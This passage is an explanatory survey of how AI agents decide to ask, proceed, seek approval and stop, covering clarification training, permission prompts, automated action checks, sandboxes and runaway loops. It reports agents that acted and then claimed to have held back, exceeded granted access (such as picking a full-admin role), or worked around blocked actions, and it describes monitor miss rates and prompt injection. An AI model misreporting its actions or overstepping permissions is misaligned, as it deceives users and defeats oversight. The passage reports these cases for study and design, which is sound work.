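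When agents should have held back, they did so properly in 59.9 percent of runs. In 19.7 percent they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8 percent they took no harmful action but neither refused nor asked, so the user would not know what had gone wrong. In the remaining 2.6 percent, the most worrying cases, the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

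When the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. Search agents had a similar weakness, in that they recognized useless results but searched again anyway.

### Why a prompt is not enough

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ask when it is unsure. Li, Wu and Meng tried several prompts with Qwen2.5-7B in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026). They used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports in which some questions omit a detail such as the year. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

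| Method | Asked when the question was ambiguous (%) | Asked when it was clear (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100 | 100 | 0.177 |
| Choose whether to ask (ReAct) | 32.9 | 41.0 | 0.481 |
| Training on example conversations | 0 | 0 | 0.581 |

When the model could choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Its questions could also be too vague to help. One user wanted the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After the training described below, the model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

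A prompt can make a model more or less willing to ask in general, but it cannot give the model a good estimate of what a particular answer would change. The model needs that estimate to choose when to ask and what to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trace the problem to training. Models mostly learn to answer questions, and human or automated ratings that favour fluent text encourage safe, generic questions.

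This evidence comes mainly from small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did respond sensibly to notes about the user in the LHAW experiments.

### Rewarding information

Training can supply the missing estimate if it rewards each question for what the reply contributes. Deng and colleagues did this with a *clarifier*, a second model that reads the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and decides whether to put a question to the user. They worked in τ-bench, the simulation of customer service, and trained the clarifier as follows:

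1. The clarifier writes several possible questions for the same point in a conversation.
2. A simulated user who knows the true goal answers each one, but gives away a detail only if the question is specific.
3. A program calculates how much the exchange raises the probability that the clarifier's own model assigns to the true goal.
4. Training makes the questions that score above the group's average more likely.

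If *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer and *G* a written version of the goal that is *L* tokens long, the reward is

*R* = [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)] / *L*.

The clarifier gets zero reward for not asking and can get a negative reward for a pointless question, because irrelevant text may make the goal harder to predict. It therefore learns not to ask when a question would not help.

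Without the second term in the formula, the clarifier also earned a high reward for asking when the goal was already obvious, and the agent's success rate fell to 12.8 percent, below the 15.4 percent it reached with no questions. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good gave a success rate of 13.2 percent. With the full reward, the success rate was 17.8 percent, and the number of questions per task fell from 4.2 before training to 1.3.

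The agent in that comparison, Qwen3-8B, succeeded only 18 percent of the time even with complete instructions, so asking questions could not help it much. Across five different agents, the clarifier raised success by an average of 3.4 points in the detailed results (the abstract gives 3.7). Most of the gain came from only 50 airline tasks, where the largest improvement was 12 points, or six tasks.

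Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, trains the agent itself to ask. It measures the effect of the user's reply on the likelihood of the correct answer, *y*:

*IG* = log P(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y* | conversation without it).

The second conversation omits only the reply. Because the question stays in both, its wording alone earns no reward. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.3 to 0.9, *IG* is log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the request scores about zero. A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities so that the standard doesn't shift during training. When the model being trained calculated them instead, the final score dropped from 0.795 to 0.607.

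This reward applies only to questions the model asks, so it cannot correct a model that fails to ask when it should. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward, based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A third reward depends on the final answer. Without the second reward, the agent asked a question on 17.1 percent of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3 percent. Without the first, it still asked on 76.3 percent, but its answers after asking were worse. The agent therefore learns when to ask mainly from the second reward and what to ask mainly from the first.

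The trained 7-billion-parameter model asked clarifying questions on 87.3 percent of ambiguous requests and 26.0 percent of clear ones. Only about 16 percent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of 100 typical requests, the model would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, and most of its questions would be unnecessary. The same training worked better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3 percent of ambiguous requests and 3.1 percent of clear ones. Out of 100 typical requests, it would ask questions on about 16, and 13 of those would be ambiguous.

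### Rewarding better results

Rewarding an agent for gaining information can encourage questions that don't affect its work, such as who will read the quarterly report. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how a question affects the outcome of the task.

At a given point in a conversation, the training program usually runs the agent five times with the same simulated user. In two runs the agent continues on its own, in two it first asks a question that looks promising, and in one it first asks a different question. The value of a question is

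average score after asking − average score when continuing.

If the runs that start with the question score 0.9 and 0.7, and the runs where the agent continues on its own score 0.6 and 0.4, the question raises the average score by 0.3. An agent that continues on its own may still ask something later, so the comparison measures what this question adds to what the agent would have done anyway.

The results are used to train both the agent and a small separate model, the *controller*. The agent learns to favour choices that led to higher scores, while the controller learns to predict the value of a question without running the comparison. The controller uses these predictions to pick promising questions for the next round. It has to keep learning because the value of a question changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues stopped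 updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue without asking.

This is close to Howard's value of information, except that it applies to the agent as it is rather than to a perfect decision-maker. The difference matters when an agent ignores or misreads answers, because then even a well-chosen question doesn't help it. Picking questions by information gain instead during training gave lower average scores in all six settings where the researchers compared the two methods.

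They tested the method with Qwen3-4B on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions. It correctly chose whether to ask or proceed on 83.95 percent of all instructions, compared with 77.47 percent for the best competing method. Since the overall figure is lower than the one for vague instructions, the agent must have done worse on the complete ones, asking needlessly on more than 16 percent of them.

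The agent also did not always find out everything it needed by asking. On IN3, it recovered 67.6 percent of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, another set of incomplete requests, it obtained every missing point in 34.9 percent of tasks, although it answered 48.4 percent correctly. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the study's settings, but its lead ranged from 13.2 points in travel planning to less than one point in telephone support, where scores varied between training runs by more than the lead.

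### What simulated users leave out

All three methods rely on a simulated user who has a fixed goal, replies at once and is supposed to reply correctly. Li, Wu and Meng tested how much correct replies matter by replacing GPT-4o, their usual simulated user, with a 3-billion-parameter model. In eight cases checked by hand, the replacement's reply matched the user's real meaning only once. An agent trained with it asked for clarification on 46.2 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3 percent when trained with GPT-4o, and its score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Asking less often is reasonable when the replies are unreliable. A 7-billion-parameter replacement was right in all eight cases and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

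People also take time to answer and may resent the interruption. In CLEAT, a question carries no penalty unless the benchmark imposes one, so the controller interrupts the user for any predicted gain above zero. In real use, the threshold should be at least as high as the burden the question puts on the user. Instant replies also hide the loss of value that the timing experiment found when some answers arrived late.

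Moving the training to real users would be difficult. Deng and colleagues need to know the user's true goal to calculate the reward, and CLEAT needs to replay a conversation several times from the same point, which nobody can do with a real user.

A more demanding simulated user could narrow the gap. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, compared 16 earlier benchmarks and found none in which the user's patience could run out. In their own benchmark, Drift-Bench++, users may leave out details or state them wrongly. Each question uses up some patience, and a proposal that the user rejects uses up more. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent must act on what it knows. A question can also prompt the user to want something else without fully saying so, and an earlier answer may then no longer be true.

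Agents did better in this setting when they interacted more effectively with the user, but they still fell far short of their results with perfect communication. Zhang, Chao and colleagues also found that the same misunderstandings and changes of mind were common in sessions from a deployed agent.

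## Approving actions: people, fixed rules and automated checks

An agent may change the wrong thing even after it has searched and asked enough. In Ji and colleagues' DevOps experiment, agents ran without permission prompts and crossed a boundary in more than half of the runs in which they acted. Most coding products check a model's tool call before executing it. A fixed rule may allow or block the call, or a person or a second model may review it. A *sandbox*, an enclosed environment with limited access to files and networks, can then restrict what the action reaches when it runs.

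### From tool call to execution

The function below expands the single line that ran each tool call in the agent loop's pseudocode. It simplifies the order of steps that Anthropic documents for *auto mode*, where a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, and adds a sandbox at the end.

```
function run(call):
    if call matches a deny rule:
        return "refused by a rule"
    if call matches an ask rule:
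        verdict = ask_person(call)
    else if call matches an allow rule, only reads, or edits a project file:
        verdict = "approve"
    else:
        verdict = check(call)
    if verdict is not "approve":
        return the reason for the refusal
    return execute(call) inside the sandbox
```

In Claude Code's manual mode, `ask_person` replaces `check`, and most file edits need approval too. In either case, the model receives a refusal as an observation, so the loop continues and the model can try something else.

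The rules are lists of allowed and forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that an organisation can share one list among all its developers, who can each adapt it. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt also stops later approval requests of the same kind. A rule gives the same result every time and needs nobody's attention, but it checks only the form of an action, not its purpose. In the meeting example, a rule could allow `find_rooms` and forbid a tool that deletes events, but it could not check whether the user wanted this particular meeting moved. Rules therefore work best for actions that are nearly always harmless or never acceptable.

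A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. The user can then let auto mode review the steps or review each edit by hand. Plan mode lets the user correct the goal at the start, which is when the timing experiments found that such a correction helps most on short tasks.

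### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt protects the user only if the user can tell what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, finds that most prompts in products show one line of raw command text. Programmers can usually judge such a line, but other people typically can't. Some prompts show only a question such as "Allow this action?", while others explain why the action is risky.

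Even programmers may not be able to tell much about what a short command will do. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear how the action would affect the files. A few reports fall into both groups.

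*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt show the harness's own warning before the model's description, because a model can attach a reassuring explanation to a dangerous command. The harness should never answer an approval prompt itself. If the user stops the run, the harness should withdraw every open request so that a late tap on "approve" has no effect. The extra warning makes prompts longer, which slows approval on a phone.

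People often lose attention as they approve one request after another, which is called *approval fatigue*. Better wording does not help once they have stopped reading the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users, however, rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented.

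These rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse an agent when they have something substantive to judge.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find approval prompts burdensome. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

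Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions, and surveyed 115 more. People considered how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they checked depended on time pressure, trust and the consequences of a mistake. The researchers conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach, and the reverse.

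Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving review to a model did. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### How people supervise agents in practice

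Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people supervised agents before auto mode existed. It drew on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Claude. A "turn" in this study lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts, so one turn can contain many model calls.

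The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

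Experienced users approved fewer actions themselves and interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, in which new users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch it work and step in when something goes wrong.

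This explanation fits the numbers, but others do too. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. We also can't tell from the interruption rate whether people stepped in before any damage occurred.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns that Claude ended itself. The two halves of the table list the most common reasons separately, so entries in the same row aren't paired.

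| Why Claude stopped | Share (%) | Why the user interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12 | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
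| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or a correction, rather than to stop something dangerous. Claude could perhaps have obtained some of that information by asking earlier.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Both findings suggest that the model responds to difficulty, though neither shows that it asked at the right moments. Anthropic adds that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may have prompted others.

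In agents that customers built, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. These are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test and undo much of the work, so Claude Code users' habits may not carry over to law or medicine.

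Supervision has probably changed since then. Auto mode removes most approval prompts and encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the February figures for how often Claude asks questions may be too high for sessions in that mode.

### Checking actions with another model

The automated check is meant to let routine work continue and to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because it went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could have forbidden that role altogether but could not have compared it with the user's request.

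Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the check as a preview in March, and Anthropic made it generally available in July. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans. Interactive sessions on every plan now start with it on unless a user or administrator chooses otherwise. OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor have similar checks, both called Auto-review.

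*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex to illustrate how work is divided among the stages.

| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated check, which approved it | 713 |
| The check refused it, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
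| The check refused it, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, 720 actions would have interrupted someone, compared with three under Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues say the reduction is usually about 200-fold, though it varies with the task and settings. The sandbox handled 93 percent of the actions without needing the check.

Cursor's check blocks more of what it reviews, about 4 percent of actions according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The agent receives an explanation of each block and can usually continue in a narrower or safer way. About 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some enterprise customers who had earlier seen roughly 40 percent of their actions blocked. The improvement is hard to measure from these last two figures because the first is a share of chats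 and the second is a share of actions.

A low blocking rate is useful only if the blocks are mostly correct. In March, Anthropic ran its check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the check blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block an agent about twice in 500 harmless calls. Stopping the whole run each time would make long tasks impractical, so all three products let the agent try another approach first.

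After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses it and shows permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves.

### A test with 1,053 people

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the check with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in a project created for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode then checked the same commands.

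The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers in this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Having people routinely review every command with this level of attention would add almost nothing to the automated check.

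The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though part of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts had been clicking quickly all along.

A test project makes it possible to compare how a person and a program judge the same dangerous command when the right answer is known, which real work rarely allows. It shows that people can approve a plainly dangerous command when it appears among ordinary ones. But the 13.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how developers behave on their own systems. The testers had no files of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session, whereas Salerno and colleagues found that real decisions depend on the environment and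 the consequences of a mistake. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or more inclined to assume that nothing was real.

The test also doesn't measure how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions. Every planted command was dangerous, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent figure for harmless actions partly fills this gap, but it comes from an earlier version of the check and from Anthropic's own staff.

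Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

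Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about coding agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison worries less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation that Anthropic has solved that problem. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

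### Limiting what an action can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplied together, they give the expected damage. If a harmful proposal has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, a check that stops a share *s* of such proposals and a sandbox that limits the damage to a fraction *f* leave

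*p* × (1 − *s*) × *f* × *D*.

With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, the expected damage is one percent of *pD*, compared with ten percent for either measure alone. The calculation assumes that the sandbox limits the actions that get past the check as well as it limits the others.

A sandbox limits what an action can reach without having to judge whether the action is wise. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for shell commands, enforced by the operating system. The user sets which files and network addresses the commands can reach, and the same limits apply to any programs the commands start. The sandbox is separate from the permission prompts, although users can let sandboxed commands run without asking. It does not cover Claude's file-editing tools, which rely on permission rules. Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that Codex likewise runs commands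 on the user's own computer within file and network limits that the user controls.

By November, Willison had helped to build a version that does not depend on any one agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that make a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) run every command in a separate Linux system. That system contains only the folders the user has chosen and can contact only permitted hosts. One aim is to make smaller, less capable models safer to use.

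A sandbox needs upkeep because each new tool or network connection requires another setting. Tasks that require broad access also weaken its isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Even then, a sandbox can't prevent harm done with access the agent needs for its job. An office assistant with permission to move meetings can move the wrong one, so the prompt or the check still matters for actions inside the sandbox.

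### When nobody can answer a prompt

A permission prompt needs someone to answer it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found that four of the five harnesses it tested would wait indefinitely for an answer. An agent that reaches a prompt at midnight may therefore do nothing until morning, even if much of its remaining work needs no approval.

Claude Code defaults to manual mode when a program starts it with no user interface. Instead of waiting, it denies any action that would need approval, unless the developer has approved the action in advance or supplied another way to decide. A stricter setting, intended for automated pipelines, also turns off the tool for asking the user questions, so the agent has to guess or work around whatever it doesn't know.

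When no one is present during a run, auto mode cannot return control to a person after reaching its limit of three or twenty blocks. According to Anthropic's March account, the process ended at that point. In the current version, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working.

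## Stopping: finished, stuck or out of budget

Repeated blocks no longer end an unattended Claude Code run, but a run can end on its own in four other ways. One relies on a *verifier*, which is whatever determines that a result is acceptable, such as a test.

| Ending | What decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes no further tool call | The model's output | The work is unfinished, or the model never stops calling tools |
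| A check passes | A test or another verifier | The check covers only part of the task |
| The run stops making progress | A comparison of recent turns | Slow but useful work looks like no progress |
| The run reaches a bound | A count, a clock or a spending meter | The work may be at any stage |

The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. This is the weakest stopping rule, because it relies on the model's own judgment that the work is done. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user asking Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests on the first turn, and three fail. It reads two files on the second turn, then edits one and reruns the tests on the third, and all three pass. On the fourth turn it writes a sentence with no tool call, and the loop ends.

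This run ended because Claude wrote a closing sentence, not because the tests passed. The harness treated the passing tests as one more observation, and the loop would have ended just as normally if Claude had written that sentence after the first turn. Anthropic's kit labels such a result a success, which means only that the run hit no limit or error. A developer has to check a separate field to learn whether the model refused the task.

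An explicit final call removes some of this ambiguity. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, the agent decides when to end an attempt and does so by calling `done` with a report and a claim of success or failure. The benchmark can then check the claim and count overclaims (success reported on a failed attempt) and underclaims (failure reported on a successful one). An attempt that reaches its budget first may end without a claim.

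### What a run costs if it doesn't end

The model rereads the whole context on every turn, so each turn of a run that goes on too long costs more than the one before. For a context that starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per turn, the formula from the first section, *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2, gives the totals in the third column below. The last column converts the bill into full-price tokens, assuming that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for tokens it has already processed.

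| Turns | Context at the last turn | Tokens read in total | Equivalent at full price, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,000 | 95,000 | 22,100 |
| 50 | 54,000 | 1,475,000 | 196,100 |
| 100 | 104,000 | 5,450,000 | 638,600 |
| 200 | 204,000 | 20,900,000 | 2,273,600 |

Such totals are realistic. *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 4.17 million tokens for a coding task done by an agent, and adds that using more tokens does not necessarily improve accuracy.

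Reusing earlier computation, known as *prompt caching*, cuts the bill by 88 percent at 100 turns, close to the saving of up to 90 percent that *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) reports for input tokens. The bill still grows with the square of the number of turns as long as each reused token costs something. Going from 100 to 200 turns multiplies the tokens read by 3.8 and the discounted bill by 3.6. The roughly proportional growth that Bolin describes is in the model's computation, not the bill.

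The discount is lost if the start of the context no longer matches the previous one. In the example, losing it raises the cost of the hundredth turn from the equivalent of 11,300 full-price tokens to 104,000. Changing the model or the list of tools during a conversation can cause this. Bolin recalls a bug in Codex that kept breaking the match by listing some tools in an inconsistent order.

If the harness compacts the context to keep it below a ceiling, no turn can use more than a fixed number of tokens, and the total grows at most in proportion to the number of turns. But compaction also removes an accidental safeguard. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, runs without context management stopped when they overflowed the window, whereas an agent that compacts its context can continue indefinitely.

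### Setting a bound

Anthropic's kit lets a developer limit turns and spending. If the developer sets neither limit, the loop runs until Claude finishes. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can keep the loop running for a long time. The turn limit has to allow one extra turn for the closing message. In the example with the failing tests, a limit of two would have ended the run before Claude edited anything.

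A run can exceed its spending limit. The kit can count a response's cost only after the response arrives, so the response that crosses the limit still completes. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of the job, can also spend a little more before they stop. If a user's message is waiting when the run reaches its turn limit, the kit restarts the turn count for that message, but the spending total carries over. A program that keeps sending messages could therefore stay within the turn limit indefinitely, and only the spending limit would stop it.

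Time limits are common in benchmarks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) stopped each run after five hours and scored whatever files it had produced. Only 3.8 percent of runs reached the limit, and they scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Harder tasks explain part of this gap, since runs on the hardest tier reached the limit about twice as often as runs on the easiest. But runs that reached the limit also scored lower within each tier, averaging 39.2 against 48.6 for the rest on the easiest and 1.3 against 7.0 on the hardest. Some of the stopped runs may have needed more time, and others were probably stuck.

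A limit doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it works best as a backstop that few good runs reach, like the seven-step limit in the ReAct experiments. Developers can use stored trajectories to choose the limit.

### Infinite agentic loops

A program can also contain a bound that doesn't cover the part that repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering operations that are costly or enlarge the stored state, without an effective bound. A feedback path is a route by which the result of one round leads to the next. Such a loop may well end normally most of the time, but it counts as a failure because nothing guarantees that it will.

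Their main example comes from a project called Bisheng, in code that connects to models from the company Moonshot. Simplified, it does the following:

```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason is "tool_calls":
    output = model(messages)
    reason = finish reason given in output
    for each tool call in output:
        if it is a web search:
            messages = messages + output + tool message
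        else:
            leave the for loop
return output
```

The `while` loop ends only when the model's output has a different finish reason. The program doesn't count rounds, check the time or limit the growing list of messages. If the model calls any tool other than web search, the program exits only the inner `for` loop, then sends the same messages to the model again.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar gap. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the context and tries again, with no limit on attempts. An outsider could exploit such code by sending a request or document that keeps the model calling tools.

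Hou and colleagues built a scanner, IAL-Scan, that looks for these failures in source code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common list of facts, covering what repeats, what calls a model or tool, what adds to the stored state, and where the exits and bounds are.
2. It connects these facts in a graph. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave an agent framework (a ready-made software kit) to call it later, so the scanner adds links that the code doesn't spell out. It does this for eight frameworks.
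3. It finds the closed circuits in the graph and keeps those that a run can reach and that repeat a costly call or enlarge the state.
4. It works out what keeps each circuit going, such as the model's output, a tool's result or an error, and checks whether a bound covers the whole circuit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out candidates that the code shows to be harmless.

The fourth step must include checking where a limit applies, as well as whether one exists. Suppose an agent may take at most 20 turns per run, and another program restarts it whenever a reviewing model rejects its answer. The number of restarts has no limit, so the outer loop could continue indefinitely.

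The scan covered 6,549 Python repositories and produced 340 candidates in 264 of them. The language model narrowed the candidates to 74 reports, and two reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the failures, unlimited tool calls for 16 and unlimited conversations between agents for 14. In the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find, for example because it was a framework's default setting.

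The scanner's precision was 91.9 percent (68 of 74 reports were right), but this figure does not account for failures the scanner missed. To look for those, Hou and colleagues ran two other methods on the 264 projects with candidates: the coding agent Codex, and a language model that read the files one at a time. These flagged 239 other places, and manual review found seven real failures among them. All three methods may have missed more, and the comparison left out the other 6,285 repositories, so the 47 affected projects (0.7 percent of the total) are a minimum.

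The language model's filtering also varied, keeping 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in one repeat run and 60 in another. The reviewers confirmed each failure by reading the code, so the count doesn't measure how often real runs get stuck in these unbounded paths.

### Detecting a lack of progress

A limit would eventually stop a stuck agent, but a harness can save money by detecting the stall earlier. Avala AI's *Agent Loop* documentation describes a rule that ends a run after three turns with very little output. That rule could also stop an agent that writes almost nothing while it waits for a long build, and it would miss an agent that writes a lot but learns nothing new.

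Zheng and colleagues designed AgentLoop to judge progress by what the request still needs. They call each piece of information the answer must contain a *slot*, so a request for the price and delivery time of two printers has four slots. After each round, a verifying model reads the request, the current draft and a short summary of the evidence. It reports whether the draft is complete, what is missing, whether another tool call is needed and how confident it is.

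AgentLoop also compares the last two rounds. They count as stable if the agent called the same tools with nearly the same inputs and got nearly the same results. For texts that are not identical, the measure of similarity is

0.55 × lexical similarity + 0.45 × (words in common / all distinct words).

The controller then chooses among three actions.

| State of the run | Action |
|---|---|
| Evidence is missing or contradictory | Continue with another round |
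| The evidence is there, but the draft leaves some of it out | Write the answer from the evidence |
| The draft is complete, and either the last two rounds were stable or the verifying model is confident | Stop |

The second action keeps the agent from searching for facts it already has, a kind of waste that a turn limit can't address. If the agent has found all four facts about the printers but its draft gives only three, it should rewrite the draft.

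Zheng and colleagues tested AgentLoop with two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B, on 1,855 requests from three collections. It cut token costs by up to 88.44 percent compared with three other ways of running an agent. The paper also reports a cut of up to 76.85 percent, in tool calls according to its abstract and in the number of rounds according to its conclusion. Both figures are best cases, measured against the most expensive alternatives. AgentLoop's checks took at most 3.61 percent of the total time.

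The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The table compares the full system with a version that has its slot controls switched off.

| Collection | Rounds, full system | Rounds, controls off | Accuracy, full system | Accuracy, controls off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 3.4 | 7.43 | 0.938 | 0.612 |
| Open-Agent-Trace | 4.23 | 6.86 | 0.949 | 0.584 |

Stopping earlier can't by itself explain such a large gain. Switching off the controls also removed the step that assembles and rechecks the final answer, and losing that step probably accounts for much of the difference. With the Qwen model, AgentLoop was not always the most accurate of the systems compared, so it is safer to conclude that it saved many rounds without a consistent loss of accuracy.

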